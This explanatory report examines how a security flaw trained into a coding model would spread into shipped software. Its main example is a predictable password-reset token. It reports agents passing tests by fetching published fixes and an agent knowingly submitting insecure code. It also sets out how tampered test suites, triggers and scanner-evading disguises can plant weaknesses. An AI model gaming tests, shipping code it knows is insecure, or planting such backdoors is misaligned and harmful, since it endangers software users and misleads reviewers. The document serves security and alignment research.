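# How a vulnerability trained into a coding model would spread through deployed software

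## What a trained-in vulnerability is and how it reaches shipped code

A trained-in vulnerability is a security weakness that a language model regularly writes into code because of its training. The model may have learned the weakness from old tutorials and templates, or somebody may have deliberately tampered with its training to introduce it. A programmer's mistake usually stays in one project, but a model repeats the same weakness in code for a great many organisations at once. Nobody knows exactly how much code could be affected. In TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, estimates that around half of all code is AI-generated, but the figure is rough and Veracode sells code scanning.

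Some of that code comes from people who accept suggestions line by line, and some comes from coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's working loop, in which a program around the model, called the harness, shows it the state of the project, carries out the action it requests, feeds back the result and repeats this until the task ends. The agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that people can review before merging it into the project. A test suite, the set of automatic tests that decides whether code counts as correct, usually runs on the pull request too.

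DryRun Security, a vendor of code-review tools, tested three coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as they built two applications, feature by feature. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. The prompts gave no security guidance, and nobody suggests that the models were poisoned. A deliberately planted vulnerability would therefore appear among many ordinary ones.

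### A reset link that works

For example, when a user asks to reset a forgotten password, the website generates a random string called a token, stores it with the account, and emails the user a link that contains it. Anyone who has the token can set a new password, so the process is safe only if nobody can guess the token.

Programming languages usually offer two sources of random values. An ordinary random number generator is fast and good enough for games or simulations, but it computes each value from an internal state by a fixed rule. A cryptographic generator draws on unpredictable data from the operating system. Python provides them in separate modules, `random` and `secrets`, and the choice between them can come down to a line of code. If a site uses the ordinary generator for password-reset tokens, an attacker can request enough reset links for their own account to work out the internal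 state, then request a reset for somebody else and compute the token that the victim receives. Security specialists classify this mistake as CWE-338, one of a numbered list of weakness types.

The reset link still works, so a tester who requests a reset, clicks the link, changes the password and logs in will see nothing wrong. Automated tests that check whether the token expires or works only once will also pass. To catch the flaw, someone would have to test where the token's randomness comes from, which people writing functional tests have no particular reason to do.

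Ordinary models can also produce code that works but is not secure. Veracode tested 18 of them on four classes of weakness, which did not include weak random numbers. TechRadar reports that 38% of the generated code was vulnerable, down from 44%, while functionality stayed near perfect. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that benchmarks for code models often test whether code works but not whether it is secure, which may lead developers to neglect security in training.

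The security company Theori found flaws more like the reset token when it had five models build 28 apps. Close to half of the critical findings were exposed secrets, such as hardcoded keys and default signing secrets that let an attacker forge a login session. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) traces these to quick-start templates, which are common in the training data and have defaults that pass any check of whether the app works. If that explanation is right, these flaws are already examples of unintentional trained-in vulnerabilities.

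### From training signal to repair

The path to shipped code starts with a training signal, meaning data, tests or rewards that make the model more likely to write a particular vulnerability. The model may then write it when given a relevant task. For example, a developer asks an agent for a password-reset feature, and the agent generates the reset tokens with an ordinary random number generator instead of a cryptographically secure one. The emission rate is the share of relevant tasks on which the model writes the vulnerability.

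Next, a person, a scanner or another model reviews the code, and if the review finds no problem, somebody merges it. The survival rate is the share of emitted weaknesses that pass review and scanning and get merged. The number of weak reset features that reach a codebase is the number of reset features the model writes multiplied by both rates. They do no harm until the software is deployed and strangers can request reset links.

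An auditor, a researcher or an attacker may discover the flaw. At that point it looks like an isolated bug, and it may receive a CVE, a numbered public record of a vulnerability in a particular product. The record need not show that a model was involved. Attributing the flaw to a model requires evidence that a particular model wrote the vulnerable code, and attributing it to poisoning requires separate evidence that the model writes the weakness because someone tampered with its training.

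Both the code and the model also need repair, because patching the reset feature doesn't stop the model from writing the same flaw again. All of this tends to happen late. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) notes that root-cause analysis, traceback and cleanup follow the event, as in any security incident.

### How a tampered test suite teaches the weakness

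In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check, such as a test suite, scores each attempt at a task, and an algorithm pushes the model towards attempts that pass. Developers train released coding models this way. An attacker would deliberately put a defect in the checks, but defects also occur when nobody means harm. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that passed tests by fetching a published fix, and *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes incomplete tests that give full credit for unsolved tasks.

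Suppose first that nobody has tampered with the tests. A model makes eight attempts at the reset feature, six with secure tokens and two with predictable ones, and all eight pass. A common form of this training scores each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's own reward. Every attempt earns a reward of 1, so the mean is 1 and every difference is zero. The tests therefore don't affect which generator the model chooses, and it keeps whatever habit it already had.

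Now suppose someone adds a check that only a predictable token can pass, perhaps presented as a requirement for reproducible output. The scoring doesn't account for security, so the six secure attempts fail and score 0, while the two insecure attempts pass and score 1. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting it gives each insecure attempt 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each secure attempt 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training makes the model more likely to write code like the insecure attempts and less likely to write code like the secure ones.

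This is a simplified, group-relative form of the calculation. The version that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, set out also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which turns the two values into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Practical systems also limit how far a single update can move the model. The direction of the push stays the same, but its size changes as the habit grows:

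| Insecure attempts out of eight | Mean reward | Push on each insecure attempt | Push on each secure attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no such attempt | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no such attempt |

The top row shows the attacker's difficulty. If the model never writes a predictable token, every attempt fails and the tampered check has no effect on how the model writes tokens. But even a rare mistake can be reinforced. A model that makes it once in a hundred attempts will make it at least once in about 8% of groups of eight, and a lone success gets the strongest push in the table. Programmers have made this mistake in public code for decades, so it seems unlikely that a model would never make it.

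Researchers disagree about how much faulty tests change a model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) divides the recent work into two groups. In the first, training looks robust. Noise of up to 20% in the checker left validation reward within one point of clean training, and the wrong programs that a trained model wrote seemed to be ones its base model already wrote. In the second, training amplified bad behaviour that began as a trace of contamination, and systematic errors in the checker made training stall or collapse. The paper's own comparison with the base model supports the view that wrong answers accepted by the checker are inherited from the base model.

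Both findings apply to the reset-token case. The base model has to produce the predictable reset token, or there is nothing to reward. But the tampered check errs in favour of the same mistake every time, so robustness to noise offers little reassurance.

Scoring security directly during training would help if developers could do it well. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) identifies getting a reliable and efficient signal for vulnerabilities as a key challenge, partly because many scanners need code that compiles in full.

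### What poisoning experiments have shown

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data, tests or rewards to change what a model does. A trigger is a feature of the prompt or code context that switches on a poisoned behaviour. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that has a trigger.

In April 2026 Guo and colleagues reported that they could implant a backdoor through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They mixed 200 poisoned samples, about 2% of the data, into training sets for mathematics, science and programming, and left the automatic checker unchanged. The backdoor was a jailbreak rather than a tendency to write insecure code. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have tended to refuse.

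For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on programming tasks, the success rate of harmful requests with the trigger present rose from 13.9% to 64.3%. The model scored 40.9 on the programming benchmarks, compared with 41.3 after clean training, so a developer watching the scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Guo and colleagues also found that the same 200 samples worked across training sets of different sizes.

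The experiment establishes that rewards can plant a conditional behaviour with little effort and no visible damage to other skills, but its results may not fully carry over to the reset token. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the trigger was a long set of instructions, which the paper acknowledges is easier to detect than a short phrase. The paper also describes the method as still restricted to jailbreaks. The effect did spread to a benchmark of risky code generation that the poisoned samples had not covered, but complying with a request for harmful code is quite different from putting a weak token into a legitimate feature.

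Roesner and Kohno (2026) describe a closer match for the tampered test suite in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. They gave a poisoned benchmark to coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after seeing their scores. The tasks asked for code that fetches a page over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Every test server presented a certificate that careful code rejects, so only code with certificate checking switched off could pass. Without that check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the site.

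Roesner and Kohno then gave the agents neutral tasks with ordinary public addresses. In the successful runs, the agents turned off checking in all 30 solutions. Agents that had developed against a clean version of the benchmark did so in none of their 30 solutions.

The researchers had hoped to hide the weakness in the benchmark without requiring it for a pass, but this worked poorly. The most effective benchmarks were those that only vulnerable code passed. This fits the arithmetic above, since tests that both secure and insecure code pass don't favor insecure code. The attack's success also depended on the model and the agent system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote safe code on every neutral task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack inside one agent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, but wrote the vulnerable code inside two others. The attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine did succeed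 with Qwen3.5-397B, but after the researchers had changed one of the system's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done.

The experiment's main limitation is that it changed no model weights. The agents' habit was stored in written instructions and tools, so the experiment supports the reasoning about a tampered test but does not show whether reinforcement learning would produce an equally firm habit.

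Earlier attacks poisoned code completion models, which finish a programmer's line. Schuster and colleagues first planted insecure suggestions in these models, and Aghakhani and colleagues later hid the poisoned examples in code comments. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) then disguised the weakness in working code so that scanners missed it. All these attacks relied on triggers.

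Attackers can also poison a model to target the developer's own computer. Syros and colleagues trained openly downloadable models to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, with success rates of up to 96.2%. This kind of attack immediately harms whoever runs the agent, while a trained-in vulnerability causes harm later, to people who use the finished software and may never have heard of the model.

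### With and without a trigger

A weakness with no trigger appears in ordinary use. The tampered reset-token suite contains no cue, so the model would probably learn to write predictable tokens whenever a developer asks for a reset feature. An attacker could instead tie the weakness to some detail of the prompt or the surrounding code, and the model would write secure tokens when that detail is absent.

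Suppose, for illustration, that developers ask a model for 100,000 reset features in a year. A triggerless weakness with an emission rate of 30% would appear in 30,000 of them before review, while one that needs a cue found in one request in a thousand would appear in at most 100.

Leaving out the trigger also makes the flaw easier to find. Someone who requests ten reset features from the triggerless model and inspects the code has a 97% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. Ten requests to the triggered model, drawn from the same everyday mix, would expose it about 1% of the time. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the poisoned models scored close to normal on safety tests that omitted the trigger.

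So a weakness without a trigger spreads further and is easier to notice, which affects how many systems end up sharing it and how anyone could trace it to its source. Reviewers may still overlook it, because a predictable token looks just like the carelessness they already see in agents' work.

The boundary between vulnerabilities with a trigger and those without one is blurry in practice. Roesner and Kohno tested tasks that buried the web request inside a larger job, such as installing a package. In these tasks, most of the contaminated agents disabled certificate checks somewhat less often if the description gave only an address and did not mention HTTPS. One agent went from 14 of 15 solutions to 10 of 15. Mentioning HTTPS therefore acted as a partial trigger, but HTTPS addresses are so common in software that a weakness tied to them is effectively triggerless.

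### No confirmed case

Two searches of news coverage, one general and one on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, found no confirmed case of someone poisoning a widely used model to make it write vulnerable code. The closest evidence comes from two tests of Qwen3-Coder, and neither shows that the model was poisoned.

In May 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, varying who the user appeared to be. Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt described a US government user than when it described a neutral one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models. Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors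 or deliberate insertion, and it calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

In October the AI security company Hirundo reported a similar pattern. Of the applications that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a supposed US defence contractor, 70% were vulnerable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) gives the difference as 19%, which is the relative increase over the 59% rate, not the gap of 11 percentage points. The Russian article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) notes that the gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters. This suggests that the cause is in the model, and it could be a planted trigger or an accidental association from the training data.

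Technical difficulty doesn't explain well why no case has been confirmed. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, made an openly downloadable model write code that lets attackers run their own commands. She needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100. She did this to her own copy, however. To get the same behavior into a model that thousands of teams rely on, an attacker would need access to its training data or tests, or would have to persuade those teams to adopt a tampered copy.

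## How consistently a model repeats the same weakness

Recurrence is the tendency of one model to write the same weakness across prompts and projects. Nobody has confirmed a case of a poisoned coding model in wide use, so the best available guide to how a trained-in vulnerability would recur is how ordinary models repeat their own mistakes. If ordinary models rarely repeated a weakness, a planted one that turned up in project after project would stand out from their other flaws. Recent studies, none of which involved poisoning, suggest that recurrence in ordinary models is considerable, though more uneven than some of the headline figures suggest.

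### Guessing hidden flaws from visible features

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues at the Technion in Israel tested whether someone who knows which model built a website can guess its flaws without seeing the code. They generated 1,050 programs with six models: Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok and Composer, from the code-editor company Cursor.

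Most of the programs (900) were web applications of five types: online shops, internal business tools, social media, blogs and dashboards. For each type, the researchers took five tasks and worded each one five ways, so every model produced 125 programs to learn from. One task asked for a data-visualisation platform with a light salmon background, and every rewording kept that colour. Five more tasks of each type, each worded only one way, gave 25 programs per model for testing. The other 150 programs came from a separate benchmark of smaller applications.

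The researchers then ran two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for known weak patterns without running it, using many rules, such as one for insecure randomness. To connect the findings to something a visitor can see, the researchers listed 59 actions, including logging in, uploading a file and paying. Their software assigned each finding to an action by adding up scores for clues in the surrounding code, with function names counting most. For example, one flaw was in code that showed a shared file inside a chat window. Chat scored 6.15 and file upload 0.85, so the software assigned the flaw to chat.

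Counting these pairs gives each model its own lookup table, called a Feature-Security Table or FSTab. Each row holds an action and the scanner rules that came up with it at least three times. Leaving aside a small correction for rare findings, the score that ranks the rules is:

score = ln(rule's share of the action's findings ÷ rule's share of all findings) − ln(1 + 0.8 × earlier uses of the rule)

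Suppose insecure randomness makes up 2% of a model's findings overall but 10% of its findings under login. The ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.61. If missing rate limits make up 40% of both, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The last term lowers a rule's score if other rows already contain it, by about 0.59 after one use. Most actions had only a handful of candidate rules and each row has room for 25, so the ranking rarely excluded any.

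The login row for Claude 4.5 Opus includes insecure randomness, the same class of weakness as the predictable reset token. Its row for resetting a forgotten password instead lists a missing rate limit, meaning nothing caps how many requests one visitor can make. So this model seems to use weak random numbers regularly in login code, but the table doesn't show that it also does so for reset links.

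To use a table, an attacker would browse the site, note the available actions and look each one up. The combined list had about five CodeQL rules or eight Semgrep rules per site. On the test programs, at least one listed rule matched a scanner finding 69.4% of the time with CodeQL and 72.5% with Semgrep. The same number of rules picked at random matched 10.1% and 20.3% of the time. The advantage doesn't come only from a few flaws that appear everywhere, because when the researchers left out the three most common Semgrep rules, the table's rules still matched 63.6% of the time, against 18.3% for random picks.

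### Four measures of recurrence

Kordonsky and colleagues also measured recurrence directly, in four ways that all count distinct weaknesses. Each weakness is one scanner rule paired with one action.

Feature recurrence is the share of distinct weaknesses that appear in more than one of the programs containing a given action, such as login, averaged over actions. Persistence under rephrasing is the share of weaknesses that appear under at least two of the five wordings of a task. Recurrence within a type of application is the share that appear more than once among a model's programs of that type, such as all the online shops it built. Transfer is the share of weaknesses in one type of application that also appear in at least one of the other four types.

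| Model | Same feature | Reworded task | Same type of application | Transfer to other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 42.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 35.4% | 21.4% | 31.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2% | 25.1% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 29.8% | 36.1% | 52.8% |
| Composer | 43.9% | 35.5% | 46.4% | 57.3% |
| Grok | 31.4% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 57.3% |

These figures measure the share of weaknesses that recurred, not the rate at which a model emits each one. A weakness that appears in two programs counts as much as one that appears in a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro's 51% means that about half of the kinds of mistake it made with a feature happened more than once, not that it made any of them half the time. Most weaknesses also did not recur when a task was rephrased. On average, between 64% and 88% of the weaknesses in a task appeared in only one of its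 five versions.

For every model, transfer was higher than recurrence within a type, by about 18 points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as a sign that many flaws come from a model's general coding habits rather than the kind of application it is building. But the comparison favors transfer, because a weakness found in a shop, for example, counts as transfer if it appears even once in the other four types, which together contain about four times as many programs.

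Suppose a model has a 4% chance of writing a particular weakness into each shop it builds and a 1% chance of writing it into each application of any other type. It builds 25 shops and 25 applications of each of four other types. If the weakness appears in at least one shop, there is about a 41% chance that it appears in another shop and about a 63% chance that it appears in at least one of the 100 other applications. Measured this way, transfer to other types is higher than repetition within shops, even though the weakness is four times as common in shops.

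The order also reverses in some cases. GPT-5.2 scored higher within social media and within dashboards than on transfer from them, and so did Gemini 3 Flash for social media. Still, for most models, more than half of the weaknesses in one type of application turned up in another, so much of what a model gets wrong recurs from project to project.

### How much of the pattern belongs to one model

A hit in this study means only that one listed rule matched one scanner finding, not that anyone could break into the site. Most of the listed rules were also wrong for most models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of matching rules at 54.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 36.2%.

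The researchers checked a random sample of the scanners' findings by hand and found that 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine. They suggest that the errors make their measures conservative, but false alarms can also recur, because a scanner that flags a harmless template will flag it every time the model uses it.

In one case the researchers used a table to attack a matchmaking site written by Grok. The table pointed to search and login. Login had no rate limit, and in a local test the kind of pattern matching used by the search feature took 6.7 seconds to process 30 characters, slow enough for a visitor to stall the server. A third attack was inconclusive because the database wasn't running.

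The most useful test for the question of poisoning is one in which the researchers deliberately used the wrong model's table. Under Semgrep, this reduced coverage, the share of a site's actual findings that the list includes, by 16.4 points on average. The paper also gives the drop as a factor of 1.36, which implies that coverage fell from about 62% to about 46%. Coverage with the wrong table was still roughly three quarters of what it was with the right one, so much of the pattern is common to all six models. Grok was the most distinctive, with a hit rate that fell by 25.7 points when the table belonged to another model.

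In the published tables, missing rate limits appear in 15 of the 22 rows for Claude 4.5 Opus and in none of the nine for Gemini 3 Pro. Five of Gemini's rows list a debugging mode left on in Flask, a Python framework for websites. Some of this difference may reflect the choice of programming language rather than how the models handle security, because the rate-limit rule in these tables applies only to JavaScript and the debugging rule only to Python.

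*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) focuses more on the weaknesses that models share. Kahn and Hastings gave identical prompts for office automation scripts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and had Claude Code review the results. Nine of the 17 classes of vulnerability appeared in code from all three products, and 14 appeared in at least two. They conclude that the risk depends on the type of task rather than the model.

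Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training and tools for governing AI-written code, tested 16 models and concluded that each produces a distinct, repeatable mix of weaknesses (Bushell-Embling, 2026, *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses*). Each model built the same application ten times in each of 11 frameworks, for a total of 1,760 codebases. Repeating a task ten times is a good way to measure consistency, but the company's *AI Trust Index* (2026) describes the results as observed and not statistically tested. In this first round, one fixed model also did the planning and supervising for all the others, which may have made their code more alike.

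These conclusions are compatible because models can make the same kinds of mistake at different rates, which is roughly what the wrong-table test suggests. The framework also matters. Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* ranked one model fifth overall but last in a particular framework. A profile measured on one kind of project may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's work on others.

### What goes wrong in whole applications

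DryRun Security, Theori and Secure Code Warrior, which all sell products for securing code, each studied complete applications in 2026. They agree on some of the most common problems.

In DryRun's test, both applications from each of the three agents had missing access checks. Help Net Security reports that the agents wrote rate-limiting code in every codebase but never connected it. They also built a working login check for ordinary web requests, but left it off the game's live connection in all three final versions. A few flaws were specific to one agent. For example, only Claude's web application let someone bypass the second login step by disabling it.

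Theori's report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, covers 27 small new applications and one large content management system that an AI rewrote from older code. Flaws that let an attacker overload the server, including missing rate limits, made up 71 of the 196 findings in the new applications. Access-control flaws made up 11% of findings in those applications and 28% in the large system. Theori calls its findings verified but says it did not run them as live exploits.

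The studies differ on how common injection is. Injection is a family of flaws in which a visitor's input runs as a command, such as in the site's database or another visitor's browser. Theori expected to find plenty of it but reports that it barely showed up, while Secure Code Warrior lists it among the most common weaknesses in its July study. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, told Help Net Security that well-documented flaws of this kind need little context to recognise and fix, whereas a rate limit depends on how much traffic the whole system should handle.

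*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) also found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 applications it audited. Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and letting an agent build it with little human involvement. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which an agent had written at least 90% of the code, then chose 200 that were live on the internet to audit. They used AI tools to find candidate flaws, and two of the researchers had to agree that each one was exploitable. Broken access control affected 64% of the audited applications, and injection affected 54%.

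Theori's own data partly explain the disagreement. Only three of the 196 findings in its new applications were injection flaws, but the rewritten system had 41 among its 238 findings, or 17%, almost exactly the share that Deng and colleagues found. Size is one possible reason, since the median application in their collection had more than 8,000 lines of code, and a larger application has more places where someone can forget to clean the input. Theori's large system was also a single rewrite of an old program, so it may have inherited weaknesses from the original design. The claim that models have stopped writing injection flaws is best supported for small, new applications written by recent models.

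How the flaws arose also helps explain why they recur. Deng and colleagues traced 55.5% of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to security rules that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as checking input on the server. Another 100 came from fixes that removed a visible error by weakening a security control. One login page accepted any registered email address without a password, beneath a code comment that the password check would come later. Flaws of this kind, like the predictable reset token, can pass ordinary functional tests.

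### Asking for the same feature again

Counting flaws across applications shows which mistakes are common, but not how likely a model is to repeat one when it gets the same job again. To test this, Deng and colleagues took 70 of their vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

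The flaw reappeared in 434 runs (25.8%). With the standard setup, a short prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate was 25.7%. The original applications came from projects associated with Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable, so in this setup one company's model was repeating mistakes from other agents' work, which agrees with the finding that much of the pattern is shared. The researchers chose only situations in which an agent had already gone wrong once, so these rates don't measure how often the flaw appears in code in general.

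The identical repeats give a better idea of consistency. Counting each flaw under each condition as one setting, the 70 flaws and eight conditions give 560 settings, and the three runs disagreed in 123 of them. In most of the other settings, the flaw never came back. The totals imply that it appeared in all three runs in 63 to 103 settings. So in more than half of the settings where a flaw returned at least once, it was missing from at least one of the three identical runs, which suggests that an ordinary weakness recurs with some probability rather than every time.

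Kordonsky and colleagues at the Technion ran each wording only once, so some of the variation they found between wordings may be variation that would also appear between repeated runs of the same wording.

How often the flaw returned depended heavily on the instructions. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%, and giving the agent security guidelines cut it to 11.9%. A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%. The researchers think the agent followed those instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs in which the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk and submitted the insecure code anyway.

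Newer and stronger models still have this problem. Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, repeated the flaws 39.5% of the time, but Sol, the strongest, was no better than Terra, at 26.2%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a similar plateau in the company's tests of 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote secure code most often, in 68% of tasks, while six models did so in between 50% and 53%. Veracode's scores measure how often a model fails, but not whether it fails in the same way each time.

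Secure Code Warrior's current index includes GPT-6 Astra and has dropped the fixed planning model, so the company says its results aren't comparable with July's. The index records the share of ten runs in which each weakness appears, which is close to an emission rate for that one application. It then multiplies this share by the weakness's severity and spread to get a risk score, so a model's ranking can't show how consistently the model repeats a particular mistake.

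The company also gave some models a set of secure-coding rules, and some weaknesses declined much more than others. Flaws that let a visitor run commands on the server fell by 50% to 79%, but cases of private data being written to log files fell by only 10% to 30%. Errors that the program failed to handle became slightly more common.

### What poisoning would add

Poisoning could make a model write one weakness of the attacker's choice more often. The tables in the Technion study stopped improving after about 20 programs, so an attacker can already learn an unpoisoned model's usual flaws from a small sample. But that attacker is limited to the flaws the model happens to write, while someone who has poisoned the model knows in advance which feature to look for and what is wrong with it.

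The attacker's choice of weakness involves a trade-off between added access and the risk of detection. If a model already leaves rate limits out of almost every application, poisoning adds little, though nobody would notice the difference. A weakness that models usually avoid offers the attacker much more. Injection flaws were very rare in Theori's small applications, so a model that wrote one into half of them would give attackers an opening that other models seldom provide, but it would also stand out in a comparison between models. The predictable reset token probably falls between these cases. Weak random numbers already appear in one model's login row, but a model that used them in most reset features would be unusual.

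The agents contaminated by Roesner and Kohno's tampered benchmark wrote the weakness into every neutral solution, which gives some idea of how much the rate could rise. Few of the ordinary weaknesses in the replay test recurred nearly as consistently. However, a tendency trained into a model's weights could be weaker than one stored in an agent's instructions.

It is also unclear whether better prompts would suppress a planted weakness as well as they suppress an ordinary one. Asking for production-ready code more than halved the flaws in the replay test, probably because it led the model to apply security practices it had already learned. A tampered test suite would reward the model for leaving out those practices whenever it writes the chosen feature. A developer who asked for production-ready code might then get a better application overall, but the reset token would still be predictable.

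## How agent-written code is merged and what review catches

An agent's change must be merged into the project's main branch, the version of the code that the team builds and ships, before it can reach users. A test suite, a scanner, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer may check the change before it is merged, though not every project uses all four.

Most of the evidence about this route comes from ordinary agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. Many of the studies use the same public dataset, AIDev, so they aren't independent of one another. AIDev covers five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), and its detailed records end in the summer of 2025, so the versions studied are now old. The studies are a good guide to how much attention a weak reset feature would get, but a much poorer guide to whether anybody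 would notice its flaw.

### How much code takes this route

Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both companies sell coding models. The figures aren't comparable because Google counted new code and Anthropic counted merged code, and neither figure shows how much of the AI-written code a person read or rewrote before it was merged.

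In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, outside researchers He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The engineers came close in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of pull requests carried the firm's own label for AI-written work. The firm paid for AI tools without usage limits, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

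The share of code written with AI is harder to measure in public code, because a developer can paste in a model's output without saying so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests contained traceable AI use, and the true share could be higher.

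### What the tests check

Functional tests would miss the flaw in the reset token because the link works. Testing the tokens for randomness wouldn't help much either, because Python's default random number generator produces numbers that look random. A test that searches ten thousand tokens for duplicates will find none, even though an attacker could compute the next token.

For a more targeted test, the tester sets the ordinary generator to a known state with `random.seed(1)`, requests a token, sets the same state again and requests another. If the two tokens match, the feature depends on the ordinary generator. Tokens from the `secrets` module would differ because that module ignores the seed. The test would miss code that creates its own generator with `random.Random()`, which also ignores the seed. The test takes only a few lines, but somebody has to suspect the generator before they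 would think to write it.

Agents also write many of the tests. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read through 1,293 security-related pull requests from coding agents and found that 755 included work on tests. An agent that writes both a feature and its tests will probably test for the behaviour it intended. A model trained on the tampered suite might add a test that tokens are reproducible, as that suite required. A developer who later switched to secure tokens would then see that test fail and might undo the fix.

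### What scanners miss

A static analysis tool has a better chance of catching the flaw, since common scanners include a rule for insecure randomness. If the agent calls the ordinary random number generator on the line that creates the reset token, a scanner with that rule enabled may well report it.

The rule is hard to write because the ordinary generator is acceptable for uses such as shuffling a playlist. A scanner that flags every use will raise many false alarms. One that flags only security-related uses has to infer which those are from clues such as a variable called `reset_token`. If the agent puts the generator in a general helper function called `make_id` and calls that function from the reset feature, the scanner has to trace the value between them to detect the problem.

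Vulnerabilities are even harder to detect when they are deliberately disguised. CodeBreaker, a laboratory attack by Yan and colleagues, shows that a model can learn to write vulnerable code that scanners miss, but not that coding agents in use write such code.

The tampered test suite rewards predictable tokens whether or not a scanner would notice them, so the model would probably write the vulnerable code without disguising it. This could change if the developer, as a reasonable precaution, also penalised scanner findings during training. The highest-scoring attempts would then be those that passed the tampered test and escaped the scanner, so training would favour disguised vulnerabilities without the attacker having to design the disguise. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

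A scan can also miss a weakness because it doesn't check for that type. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the added code in 8,933 pull requests for eight classes of weakness, including hardcoded passwords and weak encryption. None of the eight covers predictable random numbers, so a pull request whose only fault was the weak reset token would have counted as clean.

A team can also merge code despite an alert. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which 22.7% of the static-analysis issues that agents introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. Many such issues are trivial and may be reasonable to leave alone, but a scanner stops the reset token only if somebody reads the alert and takes it seriously.

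### What AI reviewers add

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads pull requests and comments on them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. The number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

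Developers merge pull requests less often when only AI has reviewed them than when only people have. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that, in the AIDev data, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had commented. They closed 34.9% of the AI-reviewed requests without merging them, compared with 21.6% of the human-reviewed ones.

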